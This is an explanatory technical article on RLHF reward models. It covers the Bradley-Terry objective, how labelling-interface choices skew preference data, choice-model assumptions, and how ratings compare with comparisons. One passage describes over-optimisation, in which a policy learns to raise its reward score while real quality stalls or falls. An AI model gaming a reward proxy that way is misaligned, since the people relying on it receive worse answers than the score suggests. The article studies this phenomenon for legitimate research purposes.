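# Designing a reward model for RLHF: the preference training objective and the labelling interface

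## What a preference model is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Before this, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and after that stage alone it mostly just continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush, then continues with a governor, a senator, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained with RLHF and related methods, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

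Nobody has a formula for the second kind of answer, so RLHF relies on human comparisons. People look at two or more responses to the same prompt and say which is better. A neural network learns from those judgements to give any prompt and response a single number, its score. The language model then trains to produce responses that score highly. The scoring network is called the *preference model*, or in many papers the *reward model*. Its designers determine what the scores measure by choosing the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes, and the screen and question through which people give their judgements.

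RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert divides the training that follows pretraining into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some preference-tuning methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring network, so what a comparison means still matters for them.

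### A short history

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots. They showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and fitted a reward to their choices. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter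 InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described Anthropic's chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in the last phase they gathered new comparisons and retrained roughly every week.

### One comparison from start to finish

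Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The language model, called the *policy* in this role, produces two responses. Response A gives three short steps. Response B gives the same steps and a paragraph on why they work.

A *labeller*, a person who judges responses to produce training data, sees both and clicks A. She works through a *labelling interface*, which includes the screen, the question, the answer options, the instructions, her training and any fact-checking tools. The dataset records her choice as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

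The preference model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Suppose that partway through training it scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4 for the same prompt. The *score gap*, one response's score minus the other's, is 0.8. An S-shaped function called the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−gap), converts this gap to a predicted probability of 0.69 that a labeller picks A. The *standard objective*, or Bradley-Terry loss, is minus the logarithm of the sigmoid of the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller picks A and 1.17 if she picks B. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset.

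The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five to every score doesn't change it, and the zero point has to be set by hand. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero.

About 40 contractors worked on Ouyang and colleagues' project, and the preference model's training set held 33,000 prompts. To save time, each labeller ranked four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The usual check after training is *held-out accuracy*, the share of comparisons not used in training on which the preference model scores the chosen response higher. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group and 72.4% on the groups used in training.

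Those figures are better than they look, because the training labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Their disagreement could come from firm but different tastes, or from a shared taste and a lot of guessing. *Retest agreement*, how often the same labeller gives the same judgement when shown the same pair again later, helps to distinguish the two.

### Why people compare

Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple hand-written function will often reward behaviour that isn't what the person wanted. Demonstrating the task is also difficult if the robot has many joints and an inhuman shape. But most people can watch two clips of the robot and say which went better. In the experiments, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and had to judge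 less than 1% of the system's behaviour, because a reward model learned from their comparisons scored the rest.

The case is similar for text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that politeness, tone and creativity have no single correct response to imitate, and that comparing two candidates is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Lambert makes a stronger claim in *Lecture 8* of his course, that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

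Comparisons are cheap to collect, but their reliability depends on how a team sets up the labelling. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, yet the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, which is about the easiest falsehood to catch. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. In an earlier project, labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly bad, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular individual feedback. Their labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%, with a wide margin of error).

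### What the score does next

Reinforcement learning is the best-known use. The policy writes a response, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm (in the early papers usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone this can pull the policy far from the kind of text the preference model learned on. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty and trained on

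score − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability under the model at the start of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy has moved.

A team can also use a preference model without changing the policy's weights. In *best-of-n* sampling, or rejection sampling, the team draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues used this to show their crowdworkers better responses, most often with n = 16.

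The third use is filtering, which means scoring many responses, keeping the good ones, and training on those by ordinary imitation. Filtering also includes smaller selection tasks. For example, Ouyang and colleagues used the preference model's scores to decide which version of their imitation-trained model to keep.

All of these optimise for a high score, and a known side effect is *over-optimisation*, in which the policy's score rises while the quality people care about stops improving or falls. This happens because the preference model only approximates people's judgement, so selecting hard for high scores also selects responses that the model overrates.

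Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human labellers. They trained a series of policies against one preference model, each with a weaker penalty than the last, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality rose at first, then fell, and at the weakest penalties higher scores went with worse summaries. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" preference model in place of human labellers, because measuring the curve precisely with human labels would have cost too much. For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty strength above). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), then falls. Training the preference model on more comparisons improved the outcome, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law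 for how much.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a scaling law for the gain achievable with M comparisons and a KL budget of K. The gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. If that holds, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit that the data sets on the gain by only about 40%. The paper's experiments fit the law closely, but a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels. The theory also assumes that labels follow true quality apart from random noise. A labelling interface that biases answers in one direction violates that assumption, and collecting more data from the same interface would not remove the bias.

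### From a click to a number

To infer scores from labellers' clicks, which record only choices, a developer needs a *choice model*, a mathematical assumption about how people's underlying valuations produce the choices they report. The standard model, as Liu and colleagues state it, assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their hidden values. Two pairs with the same difference therefore get the same odds, whatever the subject, the labeller or the page layout.

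"Preference model" has two meanings in the literature. Bai and colleagues use it for the scoring network. Aouad and colleagues use it for an assumption about how labels arise, so when they write that a result holds "under either preference model", they mean with or without noise in the labels. Calling the assumption a choice model and keeping "preference model" for the network avoids confusion.

The standard choice model requires preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that preferring A to B and B to C always goes with preferring A to C. One score per response can only represent transitive preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. In his lecture, Lambert lists transitivity among the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, which RLHF relies on to justify its single score, and claims that essentially none of the axioms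 hold for RLHF data. That claim is sweeping, and measurements are needed to establish how often people's choices between responses are intransitive and how much harm this does.

### Why the loss and the interface depend on each other

Suppose 100 labellers compare the pair from the wine stain example. 40 think A is better, 20 think B is better, and 40 think neither is better but click whichever is on the left when they have to choose. The table gives the score gap that training with the standard objective would produce if this were the only pair.

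| Labelling interface and handling of ties | Recorded split, A to B | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, A always on the left | 80 to 20 | 1.39 |
| Two buttons, sides shuffled | 60 to 40 | 0.41 |
| Tie button, ties discarded | 40 to 20 | 0.69 |
| Tie button, each tie counted as half a vote for each side | 60 to 40 | 0.41 |

The labellers' opinions are the same in every row. Shuffling the sides helps here only because the undecided labellers habitually chose by position. If they had clicked the shorter response instead, the split would be 80 to 20 on any two-button screen, and the network would begin to learn that short answers are good.

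The size of the gap doesn't matter for best-of-n when A scores higher every time, because best-of-n uses only the order. It matters a lot for reinforcement learning, because training balances score against the KL penalty. The policy that does best under that penalty multiplies its starting odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.5, the gap in the first row multiplies those odds by 16 and the gap in the second by 2.25.

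Published projects have made this choice in different ways. Christiano and colleagues let people answer "equally good" or "can't compare". They split each "equally good" answer evenly between the two clips and dropped the "can't compare" answers. They also changed the choice model to assume that one answer in ten is random, because people still make mistakes even when the difference is enormous. Bai and colleagues built an interface that collected a *strength label*, a labeller's statement of how much better one response is, such as "slightly" or "much" better. They dropped comparisons with the weakest label and gave all the others equal weight, so the loss didn't use most of the information about strength.

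An interface can also change which comparisons are collected. In the same project, the conversation continued from whichever response the crowdworker picked. Crowdworkers looking for harmful behaviour were told to pick the more harmful response, so their conversations got steadily worse. The data therefore contained little about how to turn such a conversation around, and no change to the loss could have filled that gap. Bai and colleagues thought the gap had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have people pick the better response.

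## Deriving and fitting the standard objective

The choice model behind the standard objective is much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 to describe players in a tournament, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Each player has a strength, which is a positive number p, and player A beats player B with probability

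p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. In RLHF the players are responses to the same prompt, and a labeller decides each match by clicking the response they prefer.

### From strengths to a loss

A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so the derivation writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score. Let a and b be the scores of responses A and B. Lambert gives the algebra. The probability that A wins is e^a / (e^a + e^b), and dividing the top and bottom by e^a turns this into

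P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)) = σ(a − b),

where σ is the sigmoid. Only the score gap is left, and it equals the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1.1 means about 3 to 1, and a gap of 2.2 means about 9 to 1.

The next step is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network's weights so that the recorded clicks are as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(gap) over all of them, where each gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximizing into minimizing. The loss for one comparison is therefore

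−log σ(gap) = log(1 + e^−gap).

Both forms appear in papers and code. When the two scores are equal the loss is log 2, about 0.693, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, so an average loss near 0.69 is no better than tossing a coin.

Besides simplifying the product, the logarithm also makes the predicted probabilities match how often labellers choose each response. Suppose labellers pick A over B eight times in ten. Without the logarithm, training would maximize the average probability of the recorded choices, 0.8σ(gap) + 0.2(1 − σ(gap)). This average keeps rising as the gap grows, so training would push the predicted probability of A toward 100%. With the logarithm, the best gap is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which gives A a predicted probability of exactly 80%.

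### What one comparison does to the scores

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(gap) − 1. Each comparison therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by the same amount, 1 − σ(gap), which is the probability the model had assigned to the rejected response. In the wine stain example, the model gave A a 69% chance, so the push has size 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 0.69 in the other direction if she picks B. Training applies these pushes by changing the network's weights, which all responses share, so one comparison also moves the scores of responses that weren't part of it.

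When labellers compare the same pair many times, the updates to the gap cancel out once σ(gap) equals the share of labellers who picked A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that with many responses to one prompt, and assuming that training can set every score freely, training stops when each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed average win rate. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. Many sets of pairwise predictions would give the same averages, and Fang and colleagues report that the Bradley-Terry set has the highest total entropy, which roughly means that it assumes the least beyond the averages.

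The second derivative, σ(gap)(1 − σ(gap)), measures how sharply the loss curves. It is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and less than 0.007 at a gap of 5. A gap of 5 predicts that A wins 99.3% of the time and a gap of 6 predicts 99.8%, so telling the two gaps apart takes a great many comparisons.

### The same formula from noisy judgement

Economists and psychologists derive the same formula from a random utility model of choice. In this model, a labeller perceives each response's value as its true value plus a random error, and picks the response that seems better. She picks A whenever the error on B minus the error on A is smaller than a − b. If the errors are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, their difference follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the sigmoid. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward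 Learning* (2026) uses this version, with a separate set of true values for each labeller.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, instead attribute the randomness to which labeller gets the pair. They assume each labeller is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias about each response. This gives the same formula, so a single round of clicks can't distinguish careless labellers from labellers who firmly disagree.

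The size of the errors also sets the unit of the fitted scores. If the errors have scale τ, the probability that A wins is σ((a − b)/τ), so the clicks determine only that ratio. If labellers are twice as noisy, the fitted gap between the same two responses is half as large. A confusing screen can therefore shrink the gaps just as a smaller difference in quality would.

If the errors are Gaussian, the normal cumulative curve replaces the sigmoid, which gives a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Sun and colleagues say that the sigmoid prevailed because it fitted data better and made the mathematics easier. They cite work on chess ratings for this, which is weak evidence about people reading chatbot answers.

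### A free constant for every prompt

The freedom to add one number to every score is wider than it first appears. Labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt. So let s(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and add c(x), which can be any function of the prompt:

[s(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [s(x, y₂) + c(x)] = s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂).

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the gaps between its responses, so the loss stays the same. Each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary zero. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a tax question scores 1, the comparisons are no evidence that the poem is the better response, because no labeller compared the two. The network still outputs particular levels, but they come from its starting weights and from how it generalizes.

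Best-of-n sampling is unaffected by c(x), because it compares responses to one prompt. The ideal policy under a KL penalty is also unaffected, because c(x) cancels when the policy's probabilities are scaled to add up to one. But a team that filters by keeping every response scoring above 2, whatever the prompt, will keep too many from some prompts and too few from others. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, an open preference model gave high positive scores to both the chosen and the rejected responses in a public dataset, Arena Human Preference, but those scores don't establish that both were good.

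### A recent recipe

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA trained a preference model with the standard objective. The team started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open chat model with 72 billion parameters, and put a linear predictor, usually called the head, on its last hidden layer. That layer produces a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The head multiplies each number in a list by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the standard code that Lambert gives, the head uses the list for the last real token, because a model that reads from left to right has read the whole prompt and response only when it reaches that token.

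The training data held 82,000 pairs. About 46,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets with human labels. HelpSteer3 labels the strength of each preference from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues dropped the pairs labelled 0 and used only the direction of the remaining preferences in their loss. They also generated pairs. For the rejected response, they had a stronger language model answer a slightly off-topic rewrite of the prompt. The chosen response was a good answer from a weaker model.

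They trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data), or about 320 updates, in batches of 256 pairs with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Longer training gave worse results. Lambert says that training for one epoch is the most common practice, to avoid overfitting.

The loss makes overfitting likely. Fang and colleagues explain that an item that wins all its comparisons has no finite best score, because raising its score always makes the data more probable. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so it has either won or lost every comparison it was in. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, where 130 models had been compared 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. One comparison is too little to estimate a separate score for each response. Training works because the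 network predicts scores from features that many responses share, which makes the task a regression. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a network on top of fixed text features, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the true score varies smoothly with the features. But a network with 72 billion parameters can also memorize individual pairs if it is trained on them often enough.

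Projects that train far fewer parameters sometimes make more passes over the data. *OR Else* reports training only a head of about a million parameters on top of a frozen model, for three epochs on 8,000 pairs. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports training a small add-on module for only two epochs because of the risk of brittle reward patterns.

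The starting model made a large difference. Wang and colleagues tested several on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Accuracy rose from 92.0% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 95.2% with the 72-billion-parameter one, and style influenced the smaller models more. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached only 46.4% in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and 91.7% with that mode off. The Qwen2.5 model of the same size reached 93.2%.

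The finished preference model then scored responses from policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy generated eight responses, and the training algorithm subtracted the group's mean score and divided by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant for the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so a prompt whose eight responses score nearly the same can change the policy as much as one whose scores differ widely. Unlike Stiennon and colleagues, they used no KL penalty.

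The loss has stayed in use since. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026) takes its RLHF rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open Bradley-Terry model, although the paper calls such scores unbounded and noisy.

### What the loss takes for granted

The derivation relies on several assumptions about labellers and about how a team collects their judgements:

- Each response has one fixed score for its prompt. Nine responses form 36 pairs, so there are 36 choice probabilities to explain, and the model has only 8 free numbers with which to do it.
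- The probability of a choice depends only on the score gap, through the sigmoid, however long or difficult the responses are to judge.
- It doesn't matter who is labelling. Halpern and colleagues describe this as treating labellers as interchangeable, with their conflicts counted as noise around a shared truth.
- Other options don't matter. The odds of A over B have to be the same whether or not the labeller can also see C. This is Luce's choice axiom, and the usual counterexample has a commuter who is as likely to drive as to take the red bus. If the city adds an identical blue bus, it should take riders from the red bus and leave the drivers alone, but the axiom has it draw equally from both. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers ranked up to nine responses at a time, so this assumption applied to their data too.
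- The comparisons are independent, and the team's choice of which pairs to show doesn't depend on the hidden values. Splitting one ranking of nine responses into 36 pairs breaks the first half of this, since one misread response can affect eight of them.

The first two assumptions have a consequence that a team can test. If people prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C at least as often as they make either of the other two choices. Fang and colleagues call this strong stochastic transitivity. It holds whenever the probability of preferring one response is an increasing function of the score gap, as it is with Thurstone's curve, and it is much stricter than requiring a consistent order.

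### When the data fit, and what training finds when they don't

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset and ask which datasets the model can represent. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record drawn at random has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. They prove that the preferences in the data fit a Bradley-Terry model if and only if there is a positive number h(x, y) for each response such that

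P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that labellers compare. The left side is the odds of y over y′. The proof is short: under the Bradley-Terry formula the odds are e^gap, so h is e raised to the score, and in the other direction the score is log h.

This factorization condition means that odds must multiply. If A beats B at 4 to 1 and B beats C at 4 to 1, A must beat C at 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. The condition can only fail where comparisons form a loop, as these three do. If every response appears in just one pair, and either response in the pair could be preferred, some set of scores will always match the preference probabilities. The usual preference dataset therefore can't be used to test whether the model is wrong. A team that wants to test this has to collect comparisons that form loops.

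Their second result gives a way to guarantee a fit. Suppose the chosen responses come from one source and the rejected responses from another, and that for any given prompt the two draws are independent. Then the data fit exactly, and the score of a response is

log(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the winning and the losing source produce it. The converse is looser. If a set of preferences fits the model, some dataset with independent winners and losers would show the same preferences, but the team's own dataset need not look like that.

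The pairs that Wang and colleagues generated are close to this case, with one language model supplying the winners and another the losers. The theorem implies a good fit for such pairs taken on their own, but a good fit doesn't mean that the score measures quality. The fitted score is the log ratio between the two sources, so any habit of phrasing that separates the two models affects the score, as does whether the response answered the question.

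Pukdee and colleagues also warn that the model may be wrong for pairs in which someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then far from independent. That dependence is a reason to suspect a misfit, but it doesn't prove one. If labellers followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly when comparing random pairs from a single policy, the chosen and rejected responses wouldn't be independent either, but the model would still fit.

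Real labellers won't follow the formula exactly, so the third result probably matters most in practice. Pukdee and colleagues show that the average loss equals a constant plus a weighted sum over pairs. Each term is the KL divergence between the true choice probability for a pair and the model's prediction, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the network is flexible enough, the sum can reach zero, and minimising the loss gives the correct probability for every pair that labellers compare. Otherwise, training moves towards the closest Bradley-Terry model as measured by this sum, in which frequent pairs count for more.

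They checked this on synthetic data by altering preferences that fitted the model so that the preferences no longer fitted, while keeping the closest fit the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to the target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that fitted and 6.6 points for the others. More data had reduced both errors, but the theorem implies that the second can't fall to zero.

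### Three responses that don't fit

Suppose there is a third answer, C, to the wine stain question, and labellers compare each pair ten times. They prefer A to B 8 times, B to C 8 times and A to C 7 times, which ranks A first, B second and C third. But the odds don't multiply as the sigmoid requires. The odds of A over B and of B over C are both 4 to 1, so the odds of A over C should be 16 to 1, but they are 7 to 3. Strong stochastic transitivity also fails, because labellers prefer A to C less often (70%) than they prefer A to B or B to C (80%), so replacing the sigmoid with another curve wouldn't produce a perfect fit.

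The rule about average win rates gives the scores almost at once. A won 15 of its 20 comparisons, B won 10 and C won 5. Set B's score to 0. By symmetry A and C then score s and −s, and A's predicted wins match its observed wins when

σ(s) + σ(2s) = 1.5,

which gives s ≈ 0.76. The fitted scores are 0.76, 0 and −0.76. The table shows what they predict, and how the predictions change if labellers compare A and C a hundred times, with the same 70 to 30 split, or never.

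| Pair | Labellers' choices | Fit: each pair compared 10 times | Fit: A and C compared 100 times | Fit: A and C never compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 68% | 62% | 80% |
| B over C | 80% | 68% | 62% | 80% |
| A over C | 70% | 82% | 72% | 94% |

With ten comparisons per pair, all three predictions are off by about 12 points, although A's average predicted win rate is correct at 75% (the mean of 68% and 82%). The lowest average loss this model can reach is 0.575, compared with 0.537 for a model that fits each pair's probability separately. With a hundred comparisons of A and C, the prediction for that pair becomes more accurate and the other two become less accurate. If nobody compares A and C, the model fits the other two pairs exactly, but its prediction for A and C is off by 24 points.

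Ten comparisons per pair are too few to reject the model. Even if the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, a mismatch this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, according to a likelihood-ratio test. With a hundred comparisons per pair in the same proportions, the mismatch would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

All three fits in the table put the responses in the right order, which Sun and colleagues argue is all a preference model has to do. That is enough for best-of-n, but training under a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. With β at 0.5, the scores from the ten-comparison fit multiply the policy's starting odds of A over B by 4.5 and its odds of A over C by about 21. Score gaps that matched the labellers' choices on each pair would have multiplied those odds by 16 and 5.4 respectively.

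## Choosing what to ask the labeller

The standard objective needs a chosen response and a rejected one, which several kinds of question can supply. A team can ask labellers which of two responses is better, with or without allowing ties, and by how much. It can instead ask them to score each response separately or rank several. Lambert considers the choice between relative judgements and separate scores the largest decision in collecting preference data. It is also expensive to change. In his example, a fairly small data vendor contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The team should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

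The table compares the formats for four responses to one prompt, which form six pairs. It assumes that a different labeller judges each pair and reads both responses. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

| Format | Responses to read | Answers to give | Most it can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice on every pair | 12 | 6 | 6 bits |
| The same with a tie button | 12 | 6 | 9.5 bits |
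| Forced choice with three strengths | 12 | 6 | 15.5 bits |
| Separate ratings from 1 to 7 | 4 | 4 | 11.2 bits |
| One ranking of all four | 4 | 1 ordering | 4.6 bits |

The last column shows the maximum for each format. A format reaches this only if every answer is equally likely and no labeller guesses, so a strength scale isn't worth two and a half times as much as a plain choice.

### Forced choices and ties

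A forced choice is quick to make and goes into the loss without any conversion, but it records a near tie and an obvious preference identically. Undecided labellers also fall back on habit. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, told their labellers to prefer the shorter response if two seemed otherwise tied. This replaces an unknown bias with a known one, but some of the recorded choices then reflect only length.

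A tie button lets labellers record that they are undecided. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". Draws make up 30–40% of the votes in the three datasets that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines, and ignoring them when updating the models' ratings improved the prediction of outcomes by 1–3%. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones, so a draw often reflects the question more than the two models. This is a problem for a leaderboard but may be less of one for a preference model. A preference model scores responses to a particular prompt, and two correct answers to an easy question may well deserve the same score.

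Labellers also differ in how readily they call a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected judgements of aesthetic quality, and individual labellers' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

A plain tie button also mixes pairs of good responses with pairs of bad ones. A "neither is valid" option separates out the bad pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One response says 8 p.m. and the other says 10 p.m., but the right answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day. Forcing a choice would train the preference model to favour one wrong answer over the other.

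### Strength labels

Lambert gives two common scales. One has five points, with a tie in the middle. The other, which Bai and colleagues used, has eight points and no tie option, so the labeller has to favour one response.

Strength labels help identify the choices labellers would repeat. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs a second time after three days. They chose the same side in 73.9% of the cases they had first labelled "much better" and 58.6% of those labelled "slightly better". The sample is small, but because of this gap the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

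Asking for the strength of a preference adds a second decision to every pair and requires a written definition of each step. Those definitions can make the rating depend more on the kind of fault than on how strongly the labeller feels about it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues allowed "slightly better" only when the responses didn't differ in correctness or in following instructions, and called for "much better" if one response was correct and the other wasn't. A labeller who thinks a wrong date hardly matters still has to click "much better".

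### Separate ratings

Ratings save work when there are many responses, because five responses need five ratings but form ten pairs to compare. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, running each comparison in both orders.

Ratings also put responses to different prompts on one scale, which comparisons within each prompt can't do. This only works if a given score means the same thing on every prompt and to every labeller. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, labellers' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Equally good responses can therefore get scores more than a point apart if different labellers rate them. Labellers in the same project agreed more closely when they compared responses. Their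 individual rankings correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

A short scale also hides small differences, since two responses can both deserve a 3 while one is still preferable. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data with language models as the labellers, uses comparisons for this reason, despite the higher cost. The thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating in many chat products costs the developer almost nothing, but it has only two levels and usually covers one response, so there is no second rated response to compare it with.

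### Rankings of several responses

A labeller who ranks nine responses, as some of Ouyang and colleagues' labellers did, reads each response once, for nine readings in total. Judging the 36 pairs separately would take 72. But a ranking records at most 18.5 bits of information, because nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, while 36 independent choices could record up to 36 bits.

A ranking can't record inconsistent preferences, such as when a labeller judging pairs one at a time prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A dataset of rankings can therefore make each labeller's preferences look perfectly transitive even when they aren't. Image generators such as Midjourney use a simpler form of ranking, showing several pictures and recording which one the user picks. A pick from four yields three preference pairs but leaves the order of the other three pictures unknown.

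### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2023. They had Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs of these responses. Thirteen rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared them in pairs, with a button for "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Both groups had the same guidelines on accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers combined three workers' answers on each item, converted the ratings into preferences for the higher-rated response, and compared the two formats.

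| | Compared: tie | Compared: response 1 better | Compared: response 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Rated: response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Rated: response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs and disagreed on 59.4%. (The paper's tables give 59.4% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its introduction swaps the two figures.) If the labels from the two formats had been unrelated but had the same totals for each outcome, they would have agreed on about 33% of pairs. Most of the disagreement came from ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%.

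Some of the disagreement must also come from having different people in the two groups. When Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of the other three, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1%. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Three people's combined answer is steadier than one person's, so two panels using the same format should agree more often than 62.7%. Even so, the headline figure overstates the effect of the format alone on human judgements.

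The language models provide better evidence that format has an effect, because the same labeller used both formats. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers in the two formats disagreed on 58% of 42,000 comparisons, and GPT-4's disagreed on about half of a smaller set. Ties were again the main cause, and GPT-3.5-Turbo picked opposite winners in about 9% of cases.

Workers' written explanations suggest why ratings and comparisons disagree. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. Raters gave response 1 a middling score because it followed some of the rules, and scored response 2 lower because it broke nearly all of them. Two of the three workers who compared the responses preferred response 2, and one of them found response 1 "kind of boring in comparison". The raters checked each response against the instruction, while this worker looked at how the two differed.

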